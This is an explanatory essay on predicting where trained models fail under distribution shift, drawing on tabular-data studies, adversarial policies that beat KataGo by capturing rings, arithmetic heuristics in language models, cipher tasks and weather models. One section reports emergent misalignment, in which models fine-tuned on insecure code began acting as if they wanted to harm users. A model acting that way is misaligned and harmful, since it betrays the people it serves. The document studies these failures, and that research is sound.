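In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), a study of tabular data, Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that whether a remedy works depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, a builder can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new cases, without collecting new answers. Reweighting can't help if the chance of an answer for a given input has changed. For example, two families with the same income and number of children might qualify for food stamps in one state but not in another, and reweighting families from the first state won't reveal the second state's rules.

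*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) reports that covariate shift is common in image recognition, because people label the same picture the same way wherever they see it. In tabular data, the relationship between inputs and answers often changes, because tables leave out variables that matter. When it does, the training data may contain very little information about the new setting.

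This makes one of Nastl and Hardt's suggestions less convincing. They note that if the groups differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best rule for one group is the best for all, so builders should use every feature to find the best rule they can. That would explain their results under covariate shift, but tables often have the other kind of shift, where the relationship between inputs and answers changes. Reddy and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues that suggests collecting extra features to make that relationship more stable. Choosing those features takes some idea of what is missing, which causal knowledge can supply.

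### From sturdier systems to forecasts

All these studies are about how to build a system that fails less. There is much less evidence on whether causal knowledge helps predict when a given system will fail. A builder might reasonably train a system on every available feature and still need to know how food-stamp rules differ between states to predict where it will fail.

Nastl and Hardt in effect tested one crude forecast, that a model restricted to causes will lose less accuracy in a new setting than a model without that restriction. The forecast was a bad one. But they did not ask anyone to predict how a particular model would do in a particular new setting. An expert on food stamps might have done this well, and the medical cases showed that someone who knows how the data arose can sometimes identify a failure in advance.

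The method in *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) is closer to forecasting, although it starts from a drop in accuracy that has already happened and divides that drop among the mechanisms that changed. Suppose the harbour office uses its program, which warns of a storm whenever the barometer's needle points low, for another year. Pressure is now low on 40% of days instead of 20%. The needle has also begun to stick, so it points low on 50% of the days when pressure is not low, instead of 5%.

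| Accuracy of the warnings | Needle works as before | Needle sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure on 20% of days | 87.8% | 55.4% |
| Low pressure on 40% of days | 85.1% | 60.8% |

The office sees only the first and last numbers, a drop of 27 points. Zhang and colleagues' method finds the other two by reweighting the old records one mechanism at a time. For example, counting each low-pressure day twice and each of the other days as three-quarters of a day gives the accuracy for a stormier year with a good needle.

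The share of the drop due to the needle depends on the order of the changes. The needle accounts for a loss of 32.4 points if it sticks before the weather changes, and 24.3 if it sticks afterward. The method averages over all possible orders to get the needle's Shapley value, a loss of about 28.4 points. The same average for the weather is a gain of about 1.4 points. Stormier weather would have hurt a program with a good needle, but it helps one that issues too many warnings.

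The method needs the right causal graph, as Zhang and colleagues show with a simple example. A model predicts y as a fixed multiple of x, say half of x. In one case y produces x, and the average of y rises from 0 to 2. In the other x produces y, and the average of x rises by the same amount. The model's average squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, but the cause is a change in y's mechanism in the first and in x's in the second. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the data include every variable in the graph, and that every situation in the new setting also occurred in the old one.

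Their method also requires records from the new setting, including the correct answers. The table is the useful part for a forecaster, because someone who suspected that the needle might start to stick could have calculated the 55.4% beforehand by guessing how often it would stick and keeping the other mechanisms unchanged. Partial transportability does something similar, but it searches for the worst case instead of relying on a guess.

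### Did the customers change, or the records?

The correct answers needed to check a model's predictions often arrive late. For example, a music-streaming company may use a model to predict which subscribers will leave, but only learn weeks later whether it was right. In the meantime, the company can see that something about the inputs has changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to work out from this change how well the model is doing now.

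Suppose recorded listening suddenly falls. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the software that matches customers to their listening history may have broken and be filling in zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to leave than before. The inputs can look the same in both cases.

Existing methods for estimating performance without new answers each assume one explanation or the other. Importance weighting assumes the population has changed, and gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes only the recording has changed. It matches new records to old ones and carries over the old answers. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and compared each method's estimate with the model's real F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model catches most of the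 customers who leave and most of its warnings are right. The table gives the average size of the error.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming a new population | Assuming a recording fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching broke for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method gives a good estimate when its assumption about what changed is correct, but a worse one than assuming nothing changed when it is wrong. Neither method is useful when both changes occur together.

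Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce each change separately on old records, for which they know the correct answers. If the matching software now fails for an extra 30% of customers, they replace the listening history of the same share of old customers with zeros, as the software does. They then reweight the old customers to resemble the current ones, using only features that the fault hasn't affected, such as country. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and count its mistakes.

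The tests used twelve TableShift datasets and three others, with artificial faults added to the natural differences between groups or periods. With missing-data faults, the accuracy estimates were off by the following amounts on average.

| Method | TableShift | Streaming customers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 points | 13.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 points | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |
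| Optimal transport | 5.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Reproduce both changes | 1.7 points | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

The combined method also did best in most of the other comparisons, but assuming no change was slightly better for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data. These are probably the most direct results available on whether causal knowledge improves forecasts of failure on real tables, and they come partly from the same collection on which causal features did badly. The causal knowledge was modest, covering how the company's software fills in the table and which part of the software had broken, but not what makes a borrower default. However, the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main tests, gave the method exact information about which ones were present. When that information left out some of the faults, the errors grew.

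The same approach can estimate what a repair would achieve. Fixing the needle in the stormier year would gain the harbour office 24.3 points. This is less than the 28.4 points that the Shapley value assigns to the needle, because the weather would stay as it is. In a simulated twelve-week run of the streaming model, a large fault in customer profiles was hardly worth fixing in week 6. In week 9, the best repair by far was to correct a mix-up in currency units. Ignoring the change in customers would have made that repair look slightly harmful.

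In week 8 of the same run, the model's performance fell sharply and the method missed it. The fall also occurred without the added faults, so they did not cause it. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, and Leest and colleagues did not establish why. Their reweighting assumes that customers who look alike on the unaffected features will continue to behave alike. If loyal-looking customers had started to leave for a reason not recorded in the data, neither the old records nor a perfect understanding of the company's software would have revealed the change.

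## Why do systems fail in surprising ways on tasks that are fully understood?

The streaming company didn't know why its customers were leaving, but some tasks have no such unknowns. The rules of addition and of most board games are complete, so anyone can write down exactly how the inputs determine the correct answers. Learned systems still fail in surprising ways on these tasks, so a causal model of the task isn't enough to predict failure. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go.

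### A ring of stones

Go has no hidden information and no element of chance. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all of its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe.

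KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

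They then trained a second program, the adversary, whose only goal was to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing would lose the game under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after KataGo's last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

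The researchers stopped this with a hand-written rule against passing too early, then trained a new adversary against the protected program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Against an unprotected KataGo with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it won 72% of 50 games. Yet it otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

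The new adversary wins by building a small group and letting KataGo surround it with stones that link up into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which, until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with straightforward moves and won by a huge margin.

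People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Without the trick, the best human players need a handicap themselves. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, and that many experts had thought even one win would be a good result for him.

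### The count that never ends

Human players understand the ring positions, even if Go as a whole is not fully understood. They can judge these positions correctly, and an experienced player can easily tell a novice how to avoid the trap. Neither requires perfect play, which nobody has worked out for a game with about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions.

An explanation by David Wu, KataGo's creator, appears in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*. He suggests that the network learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like walking along it in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. A ring has no ends, so the network keeps going round and counts the same liberties two or three times. Suppose a ring has five liberties and the stones around it have eight. The ring will lose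 a race to capture, but a network that counts its liberties twice gets ten and treats the ring as safe.

By Wu's estimate, the simple count works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, and when it goes wrong the group often survives anyway. Training therefore did little to push the network towards a more complicated method, and a test on ordinary games would hardly reveal the problem. Yet the same network lost 97.3% of its games to the adversary at 4,096 visits. The rules were the same, so the new opponent changed which positions came up but not which answers were correct. This is pure covariate shift, and knowing exactly which answers were correct was not enough to predict that the network would get these ones wrong.

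Wu says in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion that RobertJasiek started, that people first found the weakness in about 2020 or 2021, and that he then checked several other Go programs and saw the same misjudgements. The weakness was therefore known before Wang and colleagues' attack, but people had found it in the programs' play rather than deriving it from the rules. Knowing that KataGo misjudges a rare shape also doesn't show that a weak player can produce that shape in nearly every game. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, although many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

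In the same discussion, RobertJasiek suggested looking for gaps in a program's understanding in anything out of the ordinary. His examples included unusual applications of the rules, unusual topologies (such as rings), fights over repeated captures, hardware failures and software bugs. Somebody who knew only the rules could have written most of this list years earlier, including the ring. But the list would also have included many harmless things, much like the list of eleven medical conditions that might look misleadingly safe in the pneumonia records.

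RobertJasiek also asked how Wu could know what the network had learned. Wu replied that his account was "definitely" not proven. He had based it partly on the network's internal activity but mostly on editing positions. He would add or remove a connection, an eye or a liberty and see which stones the network expected to survive. Across many positions, the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring. These edits are causal interventions, but they reveal how the network judges positions rather than how Go works, since the rules were already known.

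### Three defences

Wu thought the error was partly due to KataGo's convolutional network, in which information about liberties moves across the board one step at a time, so a local counting rule is easy to learn. If so, a different type of network might not have the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by building a strong Go program on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

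Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences based on training. The first came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 had started 0.08%, and later a few tenths of a percent, of its practice games from ring positions. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. Both worked well against the adversaries KataGo had trained on. The researchers then trained further adversaries against each defended program and measured how often these adversaries won when the defender used 65,536 visits per move.

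| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% |

All three of these adversaries won by capturing rings, though the rings differed in size and in the shape of the group inside. Humans find the differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another. The networks apparently learned to handle some versions without learning the general idea. One failure mode to a person may therefore be many separate ones to the network, and fixing the known cases is little evidence that the network can handle the rest.

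Since convolution is not the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. This is compatible with Wu's counting explanation, because rings would be just as rare in a transformer's practice games. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

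A later design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that this design cut an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But KataGo's defended networks also looked strong until somebody trained a new adversary against them, so one would want to see the same test on this design before calling the problem mostly solved. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reports that KataGo itself now has a transformer network that gives much stronger analysis. That network may still have the weakness, since Tseng and colleagues found in 2024 that a transformer alone did not remove it.

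One of the new attacks, which the researchers call the gift attack, uses Go's "superko" rule instead of rings. The rule forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently for no benefit, in a position where the rule stops it from capturing back. The adversary uses this to rescue a group that had seemed dead. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's network from the end of 2023, at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

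KataGo was trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks which moves the rule forbids. The relevant part of the task's causal model was therefore available to the system at every move, but the system still failed to use it in this position.

### Sums without an algorithm

Go is so hard that any learned player must rely on approximations, but addition has a short method that always works, which children learn. A language model is a network trained to predict text, and its training text usually describes this method many times. Yet *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each narrow down the answer.

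The paper classifies individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, by the heuristic they seem to follow. One neuron most strongly supports the answers "5", "005" and "05", then several larger numbers such as 948 and 891. The paper lists two heuristics for it, one based on the pattern of digits in the answer and one for answers between 4 and 6. A neuron like this makes some answers more likely but can't add. The model is right when enough such neurons support the correct answer.

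An invented program that adds two numbers using only two heuristics shows how this affects errors. The first heuristic rounds both numbers to the nearest ten (fives go up), adds them, and allows only the ten whole numbers from five below that sum to four above it. The second finds the correct last digit. Only one number satisfies both. For 48 + 29, the first heuristic gives 50 + 30 = 80 and allows 75 to 84, the second requires a last digit of 7, and the program correctly answers 77.

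For 34 + 23, however, the first heuristic gives 30 + 20 = 50 and allows 45 to 54. The only number in this range that ends in 7 is 47, but the correct answer is 57. The table compares this program with a pupil who uses the school method but always forgets to carry.

| Sum | Correct answer | Pupil who forgets to carry | Program with two heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 + 29 | 77 | 67 | 77 |
| 34 + 23 | 57 | 57 | 47 |
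| 36 + 27 | 63 | 53 | 73 |

The program gets 48 + 29 right and 34 + 23 wrong, although only the first sum needs carrying. A teacher who thinks about how addition works would expect mistakes on sums that need carrying, which is where the pupil makes them. The program fails when both numbers are well above the nearest multiple of ten, or both are well below it, because the rounding errors then add up. This happens for 25 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and the answer is then wrong by exactly ten. If every number in a test ended in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2, the program would make no mistakes.

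Real language models have far more heuristics than this, and the heuristics overlap, so the models' errors will be less regular. The study is also from 2024, and newer models may use different heuristics or make fewer mistakes. Many systems can now pass a sum to a calculator program, which produces the answer in place of the heuristics. But given the paper's finding, we can't assume that a model that usually adds correctly uses the method people use, or that it will make the mistakes people make.

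### Insecure code and bad behaviour

The failures described so far occurred on the task the system was trained for. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found one outside that task. They fine-tuned language models, which means training already-trained models a little further, on a narrow set of examples of code with security holes. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved badly when asked questions unrelated to programming. This became known as emergent misalignment.

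A security expert can say which code is insecure and why, and would have correctly predicted that models fine-tuned on insecure code would write more of it. But that knowledge gives no obvious reason to expect the models to become broadly misaligned, as they did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) remarks that a narrow change from such narrow training would have needed no explanation. The same paper describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same code but presented it as material for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself can't have been responsible.

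At least two rules fit the original examples. A model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or it could learn to act like somebody who wants to harm the user. Both rules produce the same code and differ only on questions that the fine-tuning examples never include. This is underspecification again, as with the 50 ResNets, but the ResNets differed by only a few percentage points on pixelated photographs, and the possible systems here differ much more.

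Later work supports the idea that the models learned something like the second rule. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found patterns in the networks' internal activity that correspond to types of character, and one "toxic persona" pattern had an especially strong influence on the bad behaviour. The paper also found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad answers in fields other than code. It occurred even in models without safety training, so it can't simply result from fine-tuning wearing away that training. A small amount of further training on harmless examples could reverse it.

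A competing explanation is that the broad change is accidental, because some of the training adjustments that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this by identifying a small set of internal patterns that exist before fine-tuning and are shared by four unrelated kinds of bad example. Removing these patterns from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them from the training adjustments themselves left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. This counts against the accident explanation, which would lead one to expect a larger drop.

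With these results in hand, one can draw a causal graph that would have predicted the failure:

code ← author's intentions → everything else the author writes

The causal graph here has the same shape as the barometer graph. Language models first learn from text written by people, and someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program probably has bad intentions in general. A model trained to produce such code may therefore pick up that person's other traits. The graph also fits the control experiment, because a security course gives the programmer an innocent reason to write the same code. Defenders of causal models could fairly say that the forecasters should have modelled the people who write programs instead of programming itself.

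The graph came after the result, though, and it makes at least one doubtful prediction. If evidence of a bad character is what matters, fine-tuning on stories about villains should cause emergent misalignment as well as fine-tuning on insecure code does. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the relevant internal patterns in four models back to a million web documents, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did when the researchers turned it into artificial pairs of instructions and responses.

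One could extend the graph to explain this too, since a novelist who writes about a murderer is not usually a murderer. But a forecaster who had used the simple graph to screen training data for villainous content would have raised many false alarms over the human-written documents. The format mattered as much as the content, perhaps because the model learns how it should behave from responses to instructions, but learns only how stories go from stories. Predicting that would have required knowing something about training as well as about people.

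### One set of rules, many learned players

Wang and colleagues have evidence from a single KataGo training run that the rules of Go do not determine where a learned player fails. The player's weaknesses changed during training, although the rules stayed the same. Their adversary for the latest network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. An attack on that early network did not work well against the later ones either.

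Some weaknesses are nevertheless widespread. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that had learned by self-play. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs, and people have since used rings to beat several others. A forecaster in 2023 could reasonably have predicted from the record of similar programs that the next one would misjudge rings, and would hardly have needed to know how to play Go.

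Knowing the rules still helped in two ways. A computer can apply them to decide who has won, so the adversary could learn from as many games as it needed without a human judge. A hospital looking for failures in the same way would need somebody to find out whether each patient is really ill. The rules also let people work out the consequences of a rule the network has learned, once they suspect what it is. If Wu's guess about how the network counts liberties is right, the rules imply that large rings will cause trouble and that lines and trees will not.

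The third clerk in the harbour office likewise combined knowledge of the task with knowledge of the program. In Go and addition, we already understand the task, but we have to learn about the program from sources such as the network's internals, its training or many tests. Somebody who knows that the invented program rounds to the nearest ten can list all 25 pairs of last digits on which it will fail, while knowing only how to add isn't enough to identify any of them.

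## Can failures be derived from the task and the training objective?

The builders of a large network usually can't say which rules it has learned, but they know what they trained it to do and roughly which examples they gave it. Combined with knowledge of the task, this is sometimes enough to predict where the network will fail before testing it. Researchers have derived several failures this way before observing them, although emergent misalignment took people by surprise.

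### Next-word prediction and simple ciphers

A language model gets most of its training from predicting the next word in text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this goal affects everything the model does later, including tasks that have nothing to do with continuing a text. They compare the effect to human back pain, which biologists partly blame on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They derived three predictions from the training goal:

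- Of two equally complex tasks, a model will do worse on the one that is rarer in its training text.
- It will do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text.
- It will sometimes do worse when the input is improbable, but this will matter less.

These predictions are risky because they cover tasks where probability should make no difference. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How" into "Ipx". A person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 2, whether or not the hidden message makes sense.

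The prediction about rare tasks rests on the general rule that networks do better with more examples. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2.

The prediction about improbable answers takes more argument. A model that predicts text has to find the most probable output for a given input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

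If the model could undo the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) would be zero for every message except the right one. P(output), which is how common a message is in general, would then have no effect. But networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden word is "jungle" and P(input | output) is 9 times as high for "jungle" as for "bridge". If "bridge" is 20 times as common in sentences of this kind, the combined odds favour "bridge" by 20 to 9, and the model gives the wrong answer.

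An improbable input has a less direct effect than an improbable answer. The model will have seen fewer similar inputs, but this matters only if the task depends on experience with that particular input. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the input's probability to matter less often than the answer's.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on eleven tasks. For several of these they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words to make the sentences less probable, and then shuffled the words to get very improbable sentences. The table shows some results for GPT-4.

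| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the probable case | Accuracy in the improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

(Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "ay".)

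The individual mistakes also fit the derivation. With a shift of 12, which is rare, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The output is fluent English but has little to do with the letters in the message. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

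McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that language models can't do the harder ones. They chose tasks on which they expected errors, because no gap can appear if a model gets everything right. They also used simple prompts, although they knew that asking a model to work step by step could improve its accuracy a lot. The derivation gives the direction of each difference but not its size, so nobody could have calculated the 13% beforehand.

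Somebody who knew only how ciphers work would have predicted equal accuracy for all messages. McCoy and colleagues needed that knowledge to see that a message's probability *should* be irrelevant, but they predicted that it would matter from the training goal and from how common different kinds of text are on the internet. In effect, they used a very rough causal model of the training process. They left out the later training to follow instructions because they considered it much shorter.

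In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had explicitly trained to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the same tests but still showed the same qualitative patterns. In one way this is better evidence for the derivation than the original experiments, because the predictions were about a year old when o1 came out.

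The "jungle" example suggests why a better model might make fewer mistakes but keep the same pattern of errors. If its reading of the letters now favours "jungle" by 99 to 1, the correct word beats "bridge" by 99 to 20. But a correct word 200 times rarer than its rival would still lose. As models improve, one would expect the remaining errors to involve increasingly rare answers.

o1 is an old model by 2026 standards, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. A system that reads every letter correctly, or writes a short program to decode the message, should show no gap on ciphers. Treating the 2023 results as a list of things language models can't do would now predict many failures that no longer occur. Looking for errors on rare tasks with improbable answers may stay useful for longer, as long as next-word prediction remains a large part of training.

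### A street map as a test

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made more use of the task itself. The researchers turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, north-west, east", and trained networks to predict the next direction from the origin, the destination and the directions so far. The correct answers depend on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, which the researchers had but did not give the networks.

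One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections and another from random walks through the city. Both were excellent by the usual test, since the turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. The first network also found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why this test is too easy. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Most positions allow the same next moves, so one can tell them apart only by looking further ahead.

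A classic result about systems with fixed states and rules, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, makes this precise. Two states are different exactly when some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. This leads to two tests:

- If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- If the situations differ, the network should accept continuations that are possible only in the first and reject them in the second.

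Anyone with a map can prepare these tests without having seen the network fail. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network then had to find its way from the new position.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Score for treating the same situation alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
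| Score for recognising differences (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with a 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The usual test could not distinguish the two networks, but the tests based on the map correctly indicated which one would handle detours better. The same was true of two networks trained on the board game Othello. The one trained on championship games did badly on the new tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while the one trained on artificial games did well on the new tests and with the forced moves.

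Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks' maps were incoherent and that this explained why the networks did worse with detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that explanation for the random-walk network. They found an accurate map inside it. From its internal activity, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They could also change the network's next move by editing its internal record of the taxi's position, so the network was using this information.

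In their account, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. Its training journeys started 9 moves from the destination, while for the journeys used to reconstruct the map, the shortest route was typically 32 moves. Some of the test journeys therefore reached situations that almost never occurred in training, where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1% of situations in training and 5.4% in the test. In these situations, the internal signal for the taxi's position became much weaker, and signals for other intersections interfered with it.

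When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of test journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of its location was probably only part of the model's problem.

They also found that the score for treating the same situation alike depends partly on the distance to the destination. Moving the destination farther away, without changing the route so far, cut the score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the network still had the right position in 99.8% of these cases.

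Vafa and colleagues therefore correctly concluded that the network had a hidden weakness, but they apparently misidentified it. The difference matters for forecasting because an incoherent map would cause errors all over the city, whereas a network that loses track of its position should fail mainly on long, unusual journeys. The training data alone could have suggested this, through a comparison of 9 moves with 32. The original explanation may still be correct for the network trained on shortest routes, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only about 13% of intersections from that network's activity.

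A narrower network trained on the same random walks with the same objective completed 77.5% of journeys with detours, compared with 63.1% for the original network. A prediction derived only from the task, the data and the objective would have been the same for both.

### Removing what holds a molecule in place

The researchers had complete rules for ciphers and street maps. The laws of physics are harder to apply to something as complicated as a protein, but researchers can still use them to work out what should happen after a drastic change.

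*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* applies this idea to AlphaFold3, RosettaFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four programs that predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. One test uses CDK2, a protein that binds a small molecule called ATP. Positively charged parts of CDK2 hold ATP's negatively charged parts in place. The researchers change the protein's sequence so that glycine, the smallest amino acid, replaces every amino acid whose side chain touches ATP. This removes the main forces that hold ATP there.

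A program that has learned these forces should no longer place ATP firmly in the pocket, whereas one that has mainly learned where ATP usually sits will probably leave it there. There is reason to suspect the latter, because the training data contain many proteins with ATP. The researchers therefore added a second protein, MEK1, which was not in any of the four programs' training sets.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* applies similar reasoning to programs that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. It reports that predicted shapes can stay the same when they should physically change, and that the programs' own confidence scores can also fail.

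This kind of test needs only a small part of a causal model. The researchers have to know that the original prediction should no longer hold for the altered protein, but not what shape that protein would take. The test can therefore expose a failure without anyone making the protein in a laboratory, but it can't show how often the program fails on the proteins that biologists normally study.

### Storms stronger than any in training

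Weather forecasting has much more complete physical models. For decades, forecasters have relied on programs that use equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Newer AI models instead learn from records of past weather, and many now do better on average. They might fail on events more extreme than any in those records, or they might learn enough physics from weaker events to handle stronger ones.

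In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by training the model FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so they removed every record with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This took out roughly all storms of categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept.

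They then tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hPa, roughly category 5. Copies trained on strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it. The other copies predicted that strengthening would slow sharply near 988 hPa and that the pressure would barely fall below 980 hPa. If the forecast began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, these copies predicted that the storm would weaken.

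This failure did not show up in the ordinary scores. All these copies did about equally well on global weather and on weaker storms, and the copies trained without strong storms predicted those storms' paths about as well as the copies trained on all the data. An early-warning centre using a copy trained without strong storms would have expected a category 3 storm when a category 5 was coming.

The range of the training data could easily lead to the wrong prediction. Even after the removal, the data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those storms get their energy in a different way and have a different relationship between pressure and wind, and including them didn't help. Including strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Copies trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific still predicted that the storms there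 would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as copies trained on all the data.

One therefore needs the training data to know which storms the model has seen, and physics to know which of them are similar enough to matter. Sun and colleagues had both and still found the transfer between oceans somewhat surprising, because the inputs indirectly reveal the location.

Another physical check would not have helped predict which copies of FourCastNet would miss the strongest storms. In a real cyclone, the force from differences in pressure nearly balances the forces from the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts departed from this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, but the copies trained on all the data did so about as badly as the ones that failed.

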